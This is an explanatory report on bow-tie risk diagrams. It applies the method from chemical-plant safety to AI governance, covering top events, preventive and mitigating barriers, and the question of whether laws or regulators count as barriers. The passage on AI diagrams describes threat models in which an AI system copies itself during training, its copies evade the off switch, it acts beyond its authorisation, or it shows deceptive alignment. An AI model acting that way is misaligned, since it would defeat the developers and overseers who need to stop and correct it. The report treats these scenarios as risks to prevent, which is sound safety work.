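# Bow-tie analysis of preventive and mitigating barriers in AI governance

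## What is a bow-tie diagram, and how is one built?

A bow-tie diagram is a one-page picture of how a dangerous activity could go wrong and how that could be prevented or contained. One unwanted event sits in the middle. Lines run into it from the left, one for each possible cause, and fan out to the right, one for each kind of harm that could follow, which gives the diagram its bow-tie shape. Across each line, the analyst draws barriers, which are measures that should stop the event or limit the harm. Engineers in the oil, gas and chemical industries developed the method for explosions, fires and toxic releases, and people in aviation, rail, mining, healthcare and banking now use it too. An analyst can draw the same diagram for a loss of control over advanced AI, with laws, regulators and company policies as barriers in place of a chemical plant's hardware.

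### Where the method came from

The exact origin of the bow-tie diagram is uncertain. *Lessons Learned from Real World Application of the Bow-tie Method* (Lewis and Smith, 2010) traced the earliest mention to 1979 course notes on hazard analysis from Imperial Chemical Industries, a British chemical company, with a link to the University of Queensland in Australia. A rival account credits Derek Viner, then at the Ballarat College of Advanced Education, also in Australia, with drawing the figure in a lecture that same year to illustrate his own model of how damage unfolds over time. According to this account, his students named it.

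The method spread after 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea. *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book* (Manton, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) reports that the official inquiry criticised the industry's understanding of its own hazards, and that Shell took the criticism seriously. In the early 1990s the company made the bow tie part of its routine safety management, and it developed the first software for drawing one. Other companies followed with their own rules, most of which they never published, so two diagrams of the same plant could differ in what counted as a barrier.

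Two documents brought some order to bow-tie analysis. The 2019 edition of IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques, covers it as a way of checking whether controls are adequate. *Bow Ties in Risk Management* gives much more detailed rules. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and the Energy Institute (EI), a professional body in London, published it in September 2018 as a "concept book", CCPS's label for books on newer techniques on which the industry has not yet reached consensus. Its rules are therefore considered proposals from experienced users and are not binding. People who worked on the book also wrote most of the papers and slides that explain it, so agreement among these sources is not independent support for the rules.

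### From hazard to threats: a pressure vessel

In this invented example, a team draws a bow tie for a chemical works that stores liquefied ammonia in a steel pressure vessel. The team follows the steps that practitioners recommend.

The team starts with the hazard, the activity or thing that could cause harm. Manton and colleagues want the description to include the scale and setting, because a generic hazard leads to a generic diagram. They would replace "LPG" (liquefied petroleum gas) with "storing 50 tons of LPG in a bullet" (a cylindrical tank). Similarly, the team writes "storing 50 tonnes of liquefied ammonia under pressure, 300 metres from houses". A hazard in this sense is normal. The works exists to handle ammonia, and the ammonia harms nobody as long as it stays in the vessel.

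The next element is the top event, the moment when control over the hazard is lost, before the final harm. In this example, the vessel's steel gives way and ammonia escapes. Manton and colleagues call it the "oh no" moment and stress that people still have time to act after it.

A consequence is a harmful outcome that can follow the top event. The team writes down two: the blast and flying metal from a burst vessel could kill people in the control room, and a toxic cloud from a burst or a leak could drift to the houses. The team describes each consequence in its worst credible form, assuming no barrier works, to see how much the barriers have to achieve.

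After the consequences, the team identifies threats, the causes on the left of the diagram that would lead to the top event if no barrier stopped them. Practitioners disagree about whether to identify causes or consequences first. Lewis and Smith ask about causes first, whereas Manton and colleagues advise starting with consequences, because a team that knows what harm it fears can tell which causes are worth including. Starting with consequences seems better for an unfamiliar hazard, where a list of possible causes has no natural end.

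Each threat has to be specific and able to cause the top event on its own. The team would rewrite "corrosion" as "external corrosion thins the vessel wall". Manton and colleagues reject "overpressure" as too general, so the team asks what would raise the pressure and writes "feed pump keeps pumping into a full vessel". If two conditions do damage only in combination, the team has to write them as a single threat. In an example from the same paper, starting operation with an isolation valve in the wrong position is a valid threat, but "start-up" is too vague and an open valve by itself is only a failed barrier.

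### What counts as a barrier

The team now has four lines and a knot in the middle, and it can put barriers on them. A preventive barrier sits on the left, between a threat and the top event. A mitigating barrier sits on the right, between the top event and a consequence. Cowley, Scanlon and colleagues (2018), in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a set of slides with the same title as the book, define a barrier as a measure that "on its own" can prevent a threat from developing into the top event, or can mitigate the consequences once the top event has occurred. It must meet three criteria:

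- Effective. A preventive barrier must be capable of stopping the threat completely and without help. A mitigating barrier must be capable of reducing the consequence.
- Independent. The barrier must have no failure mode in common with other barriers. Manton and colleagues add that it must be independent of the threat as well, so that the threat cannot knock out the very thing that should stop it.
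- Auditable. Someone must have a means of checking that the barrier works, against a stated standard of performance.

An active barrier, one that has to respond to something, must also be able to detect that something is going wrong, decide what to do about it, and act. A measure that lacks any of these three functions does not count as an active barrier.

A gas detector beside the ammonia vessel is not a barrier under this rule, because by itself it can only detect a leak. It sounds an alarm in the control room, but if nobody responds, the ammonia keeps escaping. A shutdown valve alone is not a barrier either, because it stays open until someone or something closes it. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) report in a conference paper, also titled *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, that diagrams frequently list a lone shutdown valve or fire pump as a barrier. The detector, operator and valve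 together do make a barrier, because the detector raises the alarm, the operator decides to isolate the vessel, and the valve closes.

The three parts make one barrier, because the chain works only if all of them work. Suppose each part works 95 times in 100 and the parts fail independently. The chain then works with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Its probability of failure on demand, the chance that a barrier does not work when needed, is therefore about one in seven. Drawing the same equipment as three separate barriers would imply that the gas gets through only if all three fail, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. That would understate the risk by a factor of more than a thousand.

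Some barriers don't need to detect anything. A blast wall works by being there, because its designer foresaw the threat and planned for it years earlier. A corrosion protection system acts continuously without detecting or deciding anything. Manton and colleagues therefore sort barriers into five types: passive hardware, continuous hardware, active hardware, active hardware with a human in the chain, and active human, where people perform every function. The finished main lines of the ammonia diagram contain four of the five.

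| Line | Barrier | Type | Detect | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat: external corrosion thins the wall | Corrosion protection system | Continuous hardware | None needed | None needed | System protects the steel at all times |
| Same threat | Wall survey and withdrawal from service | Active hardware and human | Thickness gauge | Engineer compares the reading with the safe minimum | Crew empties the vessel |
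| Threat: feed pump keeps pumping into a full vessel | Alarm and operator response | Active hardware and human | Pressure gauge and alarm | Operator | Operator stops the pump |
| Same threat | Automatic trip | Active hardware | Separate pressure sensor | Logic controller | Inlet valve closes |
| Same threat | Relief valve, venting to a scrubber | Active hardware | Pressure pushes on a spring | Spring yields at a set pressure | Valve opens |
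| Consequence: blast kills people in the control room | Blast wall | Passive hardware | None needed | None needed | Wall absorbs the blast |
| Consequence: toxic cloud reaches the houses | Gas detection and isolation | Active hardware and human | Gas detectors at the vessel | Operator | Valves cut off the connected tanks |
| Same consequence | Water curtain | Active hardware | Separate detectors at the fence | Logic controller | Sprays wash ammonia from the air |

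Several entries are in the diagram only because the team applied the rules strictly. The wall survey counts as a barrier because someone compares the measurement with a limit and then empties the vessel; recording the measurement would not be enough. The water curtain has its own detectors because a single failed detector could otherwise disable both barriers against the toxic cloud. Johnson and colleagues make the same point about independence for a typical overpressure line, on which they count four barriers. An analyst may count the process control system and the alarm separately, for a total of five, only after showing that they have independent instruments.

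The water curtain also shows that the criterion of effectiveness is looser for mitigating barriers, on the right of the diagram, than for preventive barriers, on the left. Manton and colleagues give the example of an ammonia water curtain that covers only half of the possible wind directions and reduces the impact by only 70 per cent. If the wind blew equally often from every direction, the curtain would reduce the expected harm by about a third. A preventive barrier with that figure could not meet the criterion, but a mitigating barrier may, because a partial reduction is often all that is possible after the top event.

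It is safer to require, as Cowley and colleagues do, that barriers have no common failure modes at all. Manton and colleagues require only that a barrier be independent of the other barriers on its own threat line. That would allow one valve to serve both the automatic trip on the left and the isolation on the right, so a single jammed valve would weaken the defence on both sides of the top event.

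### What weakens a barrier

All barriers decay, and the last elements of the diagram show how. A degradation factor is a condition that weakens or disables a barrier. A degradation control keeps that factor from weakening the barrier but does nothing to stop the threat itself. Both sit on a side branch that joins the main line at the barrier they concern. Boult and McCulloch (2017), in *Introduction to the CCPS / Energy Institute Process Safety book*, give an example that fits the ammonia vessel. External corrosion is the threat, and an active protection system is the barrier. The degradation factor is that the system can run out of corrosion inhibitor. The degradation control is a regular check and refill, without which the system would stop working.

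The automatic trip also needs a side branch, as an accident at the Buncefield depot in England shows. On 11 December 2005 a petrol tank there overflowed, and the vapour cloud exploded. The tank had a switch that should have shut off the flow, but technicians had taken it out of service for maintenance a few months earlier and, as Manton and colleagues recount, had not returned it correctly, so it no longer guarded against a high level. A diagram with only a box marked "overfill shut-off" would have matched the plant's design but not its actual condition. For the ammonia vessel, the team writes "trip left disabled after maintenance" as a degradation factor, with a function test before restart as the control. Passive barriers can degrade too. At Buncefield, the heat of the fire melted the sealant in the walls around the tanks, and fuel ran out through the gaps.

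Training, written procedures, staff competence, audits and maintenance programmes nearly all belong on these side branches. Training makes an operator more likely to respond to the alarm, but it does not itself close a valve. Johnson and colleagues would leave most of these items off the diagram because they support every barrier and would clutter the page. They would draw one only where it matters particularly to a critical barrier. Their example is the competence of an operator who controls a heat-producing chemical reaction.

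Some of the vocabulary has changed, which can mislead readers. Older texts call a degradation factor an "escalation factor", because the risk escalates when a barrier fails. The UK Civil Aviation Authority still uses the term in *The origins and evolution of the BowTie methodology*, and so does IEC 31010. An escalation path is the sequence of steps by which the top event grows into a given consequence, such as the ammonia spreading from a split in the steel to form a cloud over the houses. An escalation factor can appear on either side of the diagram, wherever there is a barrier to weaken, but an escalation path appears only on the right. The 2017 paper by Manton and colleagues calls degradation controls "safeguards", a word the committee replaced after peer review of the book.

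### Fault trees and event trees

Each half of a bow tie simplifies an older, more exact technique. The left half simplifies the fault tree, which works backwards from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it, combining them with the logical operators AND and OR. The right half simplifies the event tree, which works forwards from an event and splits in two at each point where something may succeed or fail.

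CCPS and EI explain how the left half translates. Every barrier hides an AND: trouble passes it only if a demand on the barrier arises and the barrier fails. Separate threats meet at a hidden OR, because any of them is enough. For the ammonia vessel the full statement reads:

top event = (corrosion AND protection fails AND survey fails) OR (overfilling AND alarm response fails AND trip fails AND relief valve fails)

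A fault tree goes on to break each failure into its own causes, and at that point the bow tie parts company with it. Let the alarm response fail if the power is out or the operator is absent, and let the trip fail if the power is out or its inlet valve jams. The two fail together when

(power out OR operator absent) AND (power out OR valve jams)

which simplifies to

power out OR (operator absent AND valve jams)

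A single power cut disables both barriers. This is a common-cause failure, in which several barriers fail together because of one shared cause. The algebra of a fault tree identifies it automatically, whereas a bow tie shows the two barriers as separate boxes on a line. The rule of independence is meant to keep such pairs off the diagram, but whoever draws it has to find them by other means.

The right half leaves out different information. An event tree for the ammonia release would branch on whether the wind blows towards the houses, whether the operator isolates the vessel, and whether the water curtain works, giving eight possible endings. With invented probabilities of one in four for the wind, one in ten for a failed isolation and one in five for a failed curtain, the worst ending occurs in 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.005 of releases, or one in 200. The bow tie shows only the path to the consequence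 and leaves out the endings in which a barrier works. It also leaves out the wind, because the wind is not a barrier, even though in this example it affects the risk more than the difference between a good curtain and a mediocre one.

Bow-tie diagrams usually leave out numbers as well as branches. CCPS and EI treat the bow tie as a qualitative tool, and Lewis and Smith warn that most attempts to quantify one miss its main purpose, which is to show how an organisation makes sure that its controls keep working. Quantitative versions also exist. De Ruijter and Guldenmund (2016), in *The bowtie method*, accept both types and propose that people state the type they are using, which would prevent much confusion.

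Safety researchers such as Nancy Leveson, Erik Hollnagel and Charles Perrow have argued that accidents in complex systems arise from interactions among many parts, and that models showing one failure leading to the next misdescribe them. CCPS and EI reply to this objection that the bow tie assumes nothing about how accidents happen, since it lists what has to go right and a team may use any theory of causation to decide what to list. The reply is sound, but a team drawing straight lines will tend to look for causes that fit them. The remedy is a separate analysis by another method, which is the work that many people adopt the bow tie to avoid.

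Because a bow tie is simplified, operators, managers and inspectors can follow it without training in probability. In the ammonia diagram, they can see at once that the blast line has only one barrier. The side branches also prompt a team to ask how each barrier might decay, which a table of failure rates doesn't show.

### Common drawing errors

Practitioners who review other people's diagrams report much the same faults, though from experience and without a count of how often each occurs.

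- People draw degradation controls as barriers. "Training" and "procedures" appear on the main line, where they seem to block a threat that they could never stop.
- People draw a part of a barrier as the whole, as with the lone detector or valve.
- People draw far too many barriers. Johnson and colleagues reproduce a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 preventive and 32 mitigating barriers, and expect one to five on a threat line once someone applies the rules. The danger is false confidence, because managers who see 52 barriers conclude that an accident cannot happen. Quotas make matters worse. Lewis and Smith describe how a requirement of, say, three independent controls for every threat tempts teams to split dependent controls until they reach the number, and then to stop thinking.
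- People enter "human error" as a threat. Cowley and colleagues suggest asking which barrier the error would defeat; the answer shows where to attach it as a degradation factor, and what kind of error it is.
- People enter a failed barrier as a threat. Brake failure does no harm to a car parked in a garage, as Manton and colleagues point out, so the threat is driving at speed. In the same way Boult and McCulloch reject "level gauge out of preventive maintenance cycle" and accept "excessive flow into tank".
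- People put the wrong thing in the middle. For a petrol tank, Boult and McCulloch accept "tank overflow" as the top event. They reject "corrosion of the tank", which is a threat, and "tank overflow and major dike fire", which already includes a consequence. The last mistake does the most damage to the diagram, because with the fire already in the centre, every measure that could have kept the spilled petrol from igniting loses its place on the right.

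## What event should stand at the centre of a diagram about AI catastrophe?

The top event at the centre of a bow tie about AI should come before the catastrophe, while people can still do something about it. A team might write "AI catastrophe" there because that is the event it wants to avoid, but this would repeat the petrol-tank mistake of putting the fire at the centre. The example in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Top events* is a driver losing control of a car on a busy motorway, before any collision. Wolters Kluwer (2022), which sells bow-tie software, calls choosing a top event that is already a disaster a major pitfall.

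### Why the catastrophe makes a poor centre

Writers on AI use "catastrophe" for very different outcomes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) applies it loosely to several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, and also to human extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. A diagram centred on extinction has an empty right half, because nobody is left to act. If the central event is a disaster with survivors, the right half would contain little besides emergency relief, which could still save lives. Every measure that might have stopped a runaway AI system before it caused the disaster would be on the left.

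Moving those measures to the left also holds them to the stricter standard for preventive barriers, which must be able to stop a threat completely. Suppose that network operators could remove 70 per cent of the copies of an escaped AI system. This is a useful mitigating barrier if the top event is the escape, but if the top event is extinction, it is an inadequate preventive barrier and a team that follows the rules has to delete it from the diagram.

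A fault tree doesn't have this problem, because it has no right half. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses one to work backwards from a catastrophe caused by an AI far more capable than people. That catastrophe is the tree's "top event", and the nodes below it include an attempt to create a "seed AI", meaning one that could improve itself, and the presence of technology that keeps the AI safe. A team that turns such a tree into a bow tie has to choose an earlier event for the centre.

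Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives an example of an event that comes very late. Chin's flowcharts, which are not bow ties, each start from a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. Chin therefore places most countermeasures before the event, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. The scenario comes from a work of fiction, so it is not evidence that people would be helpless after an AI system first escaped their control. If the flowchart used an earlier event from the same story, people could still act after it.

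### Three candidates

No formula determines how early the top event should be. *The bowtie method*, another Wolters Kluwer guide (not De Ruijter and Guldenmund's paper of the same title), describes the choice as largely subjective and pragmatic. It recommends a moment just before the damage starts, and says teams will probably reword the event several times. The UK Civil Aviation Authority points out that one hazard can have several top events, each with its own diagram.

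For AI, three candidates cover most of the range:

- Someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that training has set. Anyone who has a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.
- An AI system acts beyond its authorisation, for instance by breaking into a computer that its developer never allowed it to touch.
- Humans lose control for good. They can no longer stop or correct AI systems, and they cannot regain the ability to do so.

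The choice of central event determines which measures are preventive and which are mitigating, so changing the event can change how a measure is classified even if the measure stays the same. The table assumes that each measure would meet the criteria for a barrier.

| Measure | Centre: theft of weights | Centre: action beyond authorisation | Centre: lasting loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff block an attempt to copy the weights | Left | Left | Left |
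| Police shut down a thief's copy before it does anything | Right | Left | Left |
| Developer isolates its test network from the internet | No place | Left | Left |
| Developer cuts off its own AI system during an unauthorised action | No place | Right | Left |
| Power company switches a plant under attack to manual control | Right | Right | Left |
| Governments jointly shut down the data centres involved | Right | Right | Left |

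Theft is a definite event and suits a diagram about a company's security, but it is too narrow for one about catastrophe, because a model can behave dangerously on its developer's own computers without being stolen. This is why two of the measures have no place in that column.

With lasting loss of control at the centre, all six measures move to the left. This event is also hard to use in practice, because nobody could tell at the time whether the loss would last. Some versions of loss of control do not happen at a particular moment. In what Chin calls gradual loss of control, many systems interact over a long period, and AI displaces human labour until people can no longer support themselves and lose their autonomy. A bow tie needs a particular moment at its centre, so this gradual version calls for another method.

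If the central event is an AI system acting beyond its authorisation, the diagram has preventive measures on one side and mitigating measures on the other, and investigators can often date the event from computer logs. But this definition includes trivial cases, such as an AI assistant sending one email without permission, so it needs a threshold of seriousness.

### What published AI diagrams put at the centre

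Most published bow ties about AI are sketches of a few sentences or a row in a table. Koessler and Schuett described two of their own in a 2023 review of risk assessment techniques for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs as well as people or better on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Their diagrams are suggestions for such companies, not records of diagrams the companies had drawn. They also cite a 2022 diagram by Chin on the deployment of a harmful AI system.

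The first diagram centres on a model copying itself during or right after training. The model might do so because it has access to the training software or spare hardware, or persuades someone to give it access. The preventive controls include air gapping (keeping a computer physically off the network) and requiring several people to approve access. Afterwards, the copies might evade the off switch, or staff might be unsure whether they had found them all. The controls against this are copy detection, incident response plans and, again, physical access controls. The central event is well chosen, because a company can still look for copies after the first one appears. Repeating the access controls is a weakness, because a model that has already defeated them may be able to do so again.

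The central event in the second diagram is that users bypass the limits on an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. They might do this by opening many accounts or stealing other people's access keys. One consequence is that they collect enough of the model's answers to train another model on them. The barriers against this are automated alerts, human review and suspension of accounts. But a limit on requests is also a safeguard, so the diagram has the defeat of a barrier at its centre. If the team instead put "a user collects enough answers to train a rival model" there, the limit could return to the left side as a barrier, and readers could see its purpose.

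Loose wording of the central event can put barriers on the wrong side of the diagram. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) includes a diagram centred on an AI providing information on how to create dangerous bioweapons. The preventive barriers, on the left, are filtering of the training data and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The mitigating barriers, on the right, are checks on customers' identity and censoring of the model's output. If "providing" means that a user receives the instructions, censoring belongs on the left, because it stops the information before the user sees it. It would be a mitigating barrier only if the central event were the model producing the text internally.

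Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, come closest to a diagram about loss of control. Their central event is "Human loses effective control over a powerful AI agent". An agent is a system that acts on its own to reach a goal. The causes are unexpected new capabilities, rapid self-improvement, and deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' aims. Red teaming, limits on computing power and tools for inspecting the model's internal workings are meant to prevent the event. On the right of the diagram, the AI pursues its own goals, acquires resources and has a catastrophic global impact. International shutdown protocols, human oversight of the AI's actions and planned incident response are meant to counter these consequences.

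This is a reasonable centre, but it is only an illustration in a table of techniques, and the details need work. "Effective control" has no time limit, so two people could disagree about whether the event had happened. The three consequences read as successive steps in one sequence, whereas a bow tie would draw them as separate lines. Human oversight on the right is also puzzling, because the top event is that humans have lost control. It could work only if someone else still had the power to intervene.

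#### Diagrams drawn by developers

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) asked 35 IBM developers who build AI agents to fill in bow ties during interviews of about an hour. Each developer came from a different product team and put at the centre one risk that the team had already tried to reduce, then added causes, consequences and controls on both sides. The risks on offer concerned product failures, such as leaks of confidential data or calls to the wrong software tool, so the diagrams are mostly about events much smaller than a catastrophe.

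Many of the controls reduced the agent's autonomy. Fifteen developers restricted its ability to adapt, for example with a fixed sequence of steps, and seven made it wait for a person's approval. Fourteen checked whether it had completed its tasks correctly, often with another AI model. Eleven filtered the data going in and out, and nine limited which data and tools it could use. One relied on a disclaimer about possible errors and called it "a crappy solution". Some developers designed actions so that people could undo them, which is a mitigating control, though others pointed out that not every action is reversible.

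Thirteen developers said that mature controls did not yet exist, and ten had trouble assessing the risks. Seventeen worried that their controls behaved inconsistently, because many of them also ran on language models. This makes the controls less independent, since a checker built on the same kind of model as the agent may miss the agent's errors.

Lee and colleagues counted preventive controls together with mitigating ones, which they call "protective", so their figures cannot show whether developers neglect one side of the diagram. The figures also come from developers at a single company who already had experience of reducing risks, and less experienced teams may well have weaker controls.

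All these diagrams are qualitative, unlike one from June 2026 that attaches probabilities to its lines.

### How one diagram leads into another

If the central event is an early one, the path from it to a catastrophe may be too long for one diagram. The usual solution is to chain bow ties together, so that a consequence in one becomes a threat in the next. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues explain how to do this precisely in *ReSonAte* (2021). They needed a machine-readable bow tie because they wanted a computer to estimate risk while a self-driving car or an underwater vehicle was moving.

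They define a bow tie as a tuple, or ordered list, of eight items: (N, C, f_t, h, f_d, f_b, f_e, f_s).

- N is the set of nodes and C is the set of arrows between them, so that C ⊆ N × N. The arrows follow the order of time and never form a loop.
- f_t marks each node as an event or a barrier, f_d gives its description in words, and h is the class of hazard.
- f_b gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that a barrier stops the sequence.
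- f_e gives the expected frequency of an event over a fixed period.
- f_s assigns each event a class of severity.

The values of f_b and f_e depend on the current state of the system and its surroundings. In a diagram about an obstructed road, for instance, one barrier becomes less reliable as rain increases and does not work at all if the radar fails. The threats in that diagram have the severity "none", the top event is "minor" because emergency braking can still prevent a safety violation, and the consequence is "catastrophic". If human extinction were the top event, the diagram would already reach the highest severity class at its centre.

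Hartsell and colleagues then require each diagram to have exactly one top event, at least one threat and at least one consequence, and no other events. Each barrier must be either on a threat's line before the top event or on a consequence's line after it. Lines may meet or divide only at the top event. A chain of diagrams breaks these rules because the event that joins two diagrams is a consequence in one and a threat in the other. The solution is to cut the chain at that event and include the event in both diagrams, so that it has one role in each.

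The frequencies carry over as well. Where one event leads to another through barriers 1 to n, the calculation is:

frequency of later event = frequency of earlier event × P(barrier 1 fails) × … × P(barrier n fails)

Suppose a top event happens once in ten years and the only barrier between it and a consequence fails one time in five. The consequence then happens once in 50 years and becomes a threat in the next diagram. If the only preventive barrier against that threat fails half the time, the second top event happens once in 100 years. The figures are invented, and the calculation is valid only if the barriers fail independently, including barriers in different diagrams.

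A published bow-tie diagram of a dam could serve as the second in a chain of diagrams about AI catastrophe. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) centres on loss of control over the spillway gates, which let excess water past a dam. Cyber, physical and operational threats lead to that event. The preventive barriers include duplicate sensors and checks on incoming data, and the mitigating barriers include manual override and emergency procedures. An AI diagram could show how an AI system escapes and end with it breaking into the dam's control network, where the dam's diagram could start. Neither the AI developer nor the dam's engineers would have to know the details of the other's system.

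### A running example

The example below is original to this report. The hazard is that a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) tests and uses a new model that can write and run software by itself.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Top event | An AI system takes actions its developer has not authorised, and the developer cannot stop it within hours |
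| Threat 1 | Testing misses dangerous behaviour before the developer starts to use the model internally |
| Threat 2 | Someone steals the model's weights to run it elsewhere |
| Threat 3 | Staff connect a test environment to real systems by mistake and run the test |
| Consequence 1 | Copies of the AI system persist on outside computers |
| Consequence 2 | The AI system damages critical infrastructure |
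| Consequence 3 | Humans lose control for good |

The words "within hours" set a threshold that excludes the stray email. The period starts at the first unauthorised action, even if nobody notices it until later. If it started at discovery, a developer that never checked for unauthorised actions would never count as having lost control. In practice, a company would have to replace "hours" with a number so that an auditor could check it.

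The time limit also determines whether an emergency stop is a preventive or a mitigating barrier. If the developer detects an unauthorised action and cuts off the AI system in ten minutes, the top event has not happened and the stop is preventive, but if the stop takes two days, it is mitigating. The definition of the top event therefore depends partly on a safeguard, which was the fault of the API diagram. The fault is tolerable here because being able to stop a system is a large part of having control over it.

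Threat 1 describes a missed danger, which sounds like a failed barrier, and a failed barrier is not a threat. Stated in full, the threat is that a developer starts to use a model with dangerous behaviour that the developer's tests missed. The model's behaviour does the harm, as the car's speed does when the brakes fail. The tests have already failed when the line begins, so they cannot also appear on it as a barrier. Limits on what the model can reach, or a monitor that triggers a shutdown, could still be barriers. A team that wanted to show the tests as a barrier would start the line earlier, with "training produces a model with dangerous behaviour".

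Threat 2 covers everything from the break-in to the moment the thief runs the model. That moment meets both conditions of the top event, because the developer has not authorised what the model does and cannot shut it down on the thief's computers. The developer has lost control of the model, but the thief may still have full control of it.

In threat 3, the mistakenly open connection to the outside and the running test of hacking ability are a single threat, like starting up a plant with a valve in the wrong position. The connection alone would do nothing, but during the test the AI system is supposed to attack the machines it can reach, and the connection lets it reach machines that belong to other people.

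Some consequences in the example are more final than others. The UK Civil Aviation Authority defines a consequence as an event that directly results in loss or damage, but copies on outside computers may do no damage for weeks. The example includes them because they link naturally to a second diagram, whose top event might be that the copies spread faster than anyone can remove them. Damage to infrastructure leads to diagrams like the one for the dam. Lasting loss of control is a poor centre because it is irreversible, but it can sit at the right-hand edge, where mitigating barriers can come before it and none has to follow.

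### Why competition is a degradation factor

Commercial competition is not among the threats because a threat must directly cause the top event, like the tyre blow-out in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's motorway diagram. Koessler and Schuett name competition as a potentially important source of risk because it may lead companies to cut corners on safety. However, a rival's product launch does not directly make an AI system break into a computer. It may lead a developer to shorten its tests, postpone security work or hesitate before switching off a profitable system. Each of these effects weakens a barrier, so competition is a degradation factor. *Common Bow Tie Errors and How CCPS Concept Book Rectifies* lists degradation factors on the main lines among the structural errors in current diagrams.

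The distinction affects what a team does next. If the team treated competition as a threat, it would look for a barrier that could stop competition altogether, and no single company has one. If it treats competition as a degradation factor, it has a more manageable problem to solve for each barrier, such as how to keep a launch date from shortening the tests. The interviews by Lee and colleagues support this view. Ten of the 35 developers said that reducing risks competed with business priorities, and nine mentioned lack of time, especially where models changed faster than teams could add safeguards. The study did not measure rivalry between companies, but one would expect rivalry to strengthen these effects inside a company.

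Koessler and Schuett object that bow ties are unsuitable for competitive dynamics because the method assumes a linear chain of causes. They are right that these dynamics are not linear. One company's early release may push a second to test less, and the second company's release then puts pressure on the first. The definition by Hartsell and colleagues excludes such loops. A side branch can record where the pressure affects one developer's barriers, but it cannot show how the pressure grows. Side branches can also make one shared cause look like several small ones, since the same rivalry may weaken testing, security and the emergency stop together.

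For the rivalry, Koessler and Schuett suggest cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how likely each event is on its own and how likely it becomes if each of the others happens. Chin's treatment of an international AI race shows why a line through a single event doesn't work. Chin lists a destabilised geopolitical environment as the hazard and war as the consequence, but describes the event between them as "Could be triggered by any event", so a team has no particular place to put a barrier.

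## Can a law, a regulator or a company policy count as a barrier?

Most laws and company policies are not barriers under the method's rules. A barrier must detect, decide and act, and a statute does none of these until somebody uses it. A policy that staff must test every model resembles a written procedure, which belongs on a side branch. The same objection applies to the "international shutdown protocols" in the diagram by Touzet and colleagues. They cannot stop anything unless somebody watches for the condition that should trigger a shutdown and somebody has the authority to switch off a data centre.

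The objection holds for much of what people call AI governance, but it does not rule out institutions altogether, because the rules for what counts as a barrier concern what a measure does, not what it consists of.

### How industry treats people and organisations

Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Representing Human Factors in Bow Ties as per the new CCPS/EI Book*, treat safety culture and leadership, like training, as support for the people who operate a barrier. Their example is a fuel tank like the one at Buncefield.

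The barrier is an alarm and an operator who responds to it, and one degradation factor is that operators fail to respond properly. Four controls on the side branch address this: a display that makes the alarm easy to see, a defined action for the operator to take, checks that operators are fit to work, and efforts to keep them aware of why the barrier matters. A "stop culture", in which staff will halt production if they have a safety concern, also supports the operator.

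These controls can weaken too, and Manton and colleagues suggest a second diagram to show how. The failure of the alarm response becomes the top event, the degradation factor becomes the threat, and the four controls move onto the main line. They are still called controls because they cannot meet the criteria for a barrier. A third diagram could cover recruitment or the supervision of supervisors, but it would add less. Manton and colleagues describe the approach as new and in the early stages of use, so its support comes more from reasoning than from experience. In AI governance, a law requiring a safety committee could matter a great deal and still belong in a second or third diagram.

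However, the operator's response to the alarm stays on the main line, even though it depends on a person following an instruction. The CCPS and EI book has separate headings for human and organisational factors as barriers and as degradation controls. It also extends the method's logic to strategic and financial risks, although its examples concern safety.

### The test for an institution

An institution can count as a barrier if it can detect a specified condition, decide what to do within a set time, and act with enough force to stop the threat even if the developer objects. The control-room operator already works inside a small institution of this kind, since the plant supplies a limit, an instruction and the authority to stop the pump. A regulator differs only in degree. Its chain of detection, decision and action runs through more people in more organisations, so it is slower and can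 break in more places.

The condition has to be specific because a general duty to monitor AI risk gives nobody anything to compare a reading with. "The model completes this hacking test without help" does. The time limit matters because the chain has to finish first:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time the threat takes to reach the top event

An operator who needs ten minutes to respond is a barrier against a tank that takes an hour to overflow, but not against one that takes five minutes, with both times measured from the moment the threat begins. Similarly, a regulator may be a barrier on one line of a diagram and useless on another, so nobody can classify it without naming the threat.

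The three criteria from industry still apply. Independence is difficult for a regulator that gets its information from the company it regulates, because it will probably miss whatever the company's monitoring misses. Auditability is easier than it looks, because a government could test an emergency order by running a timed exercise, much as an engineer tests a trip by simulating a high level in the tank.

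### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, with additional duties for models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their suppliers, so on paper the Commission can detect, decide and act.

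#### What it can learn, and when

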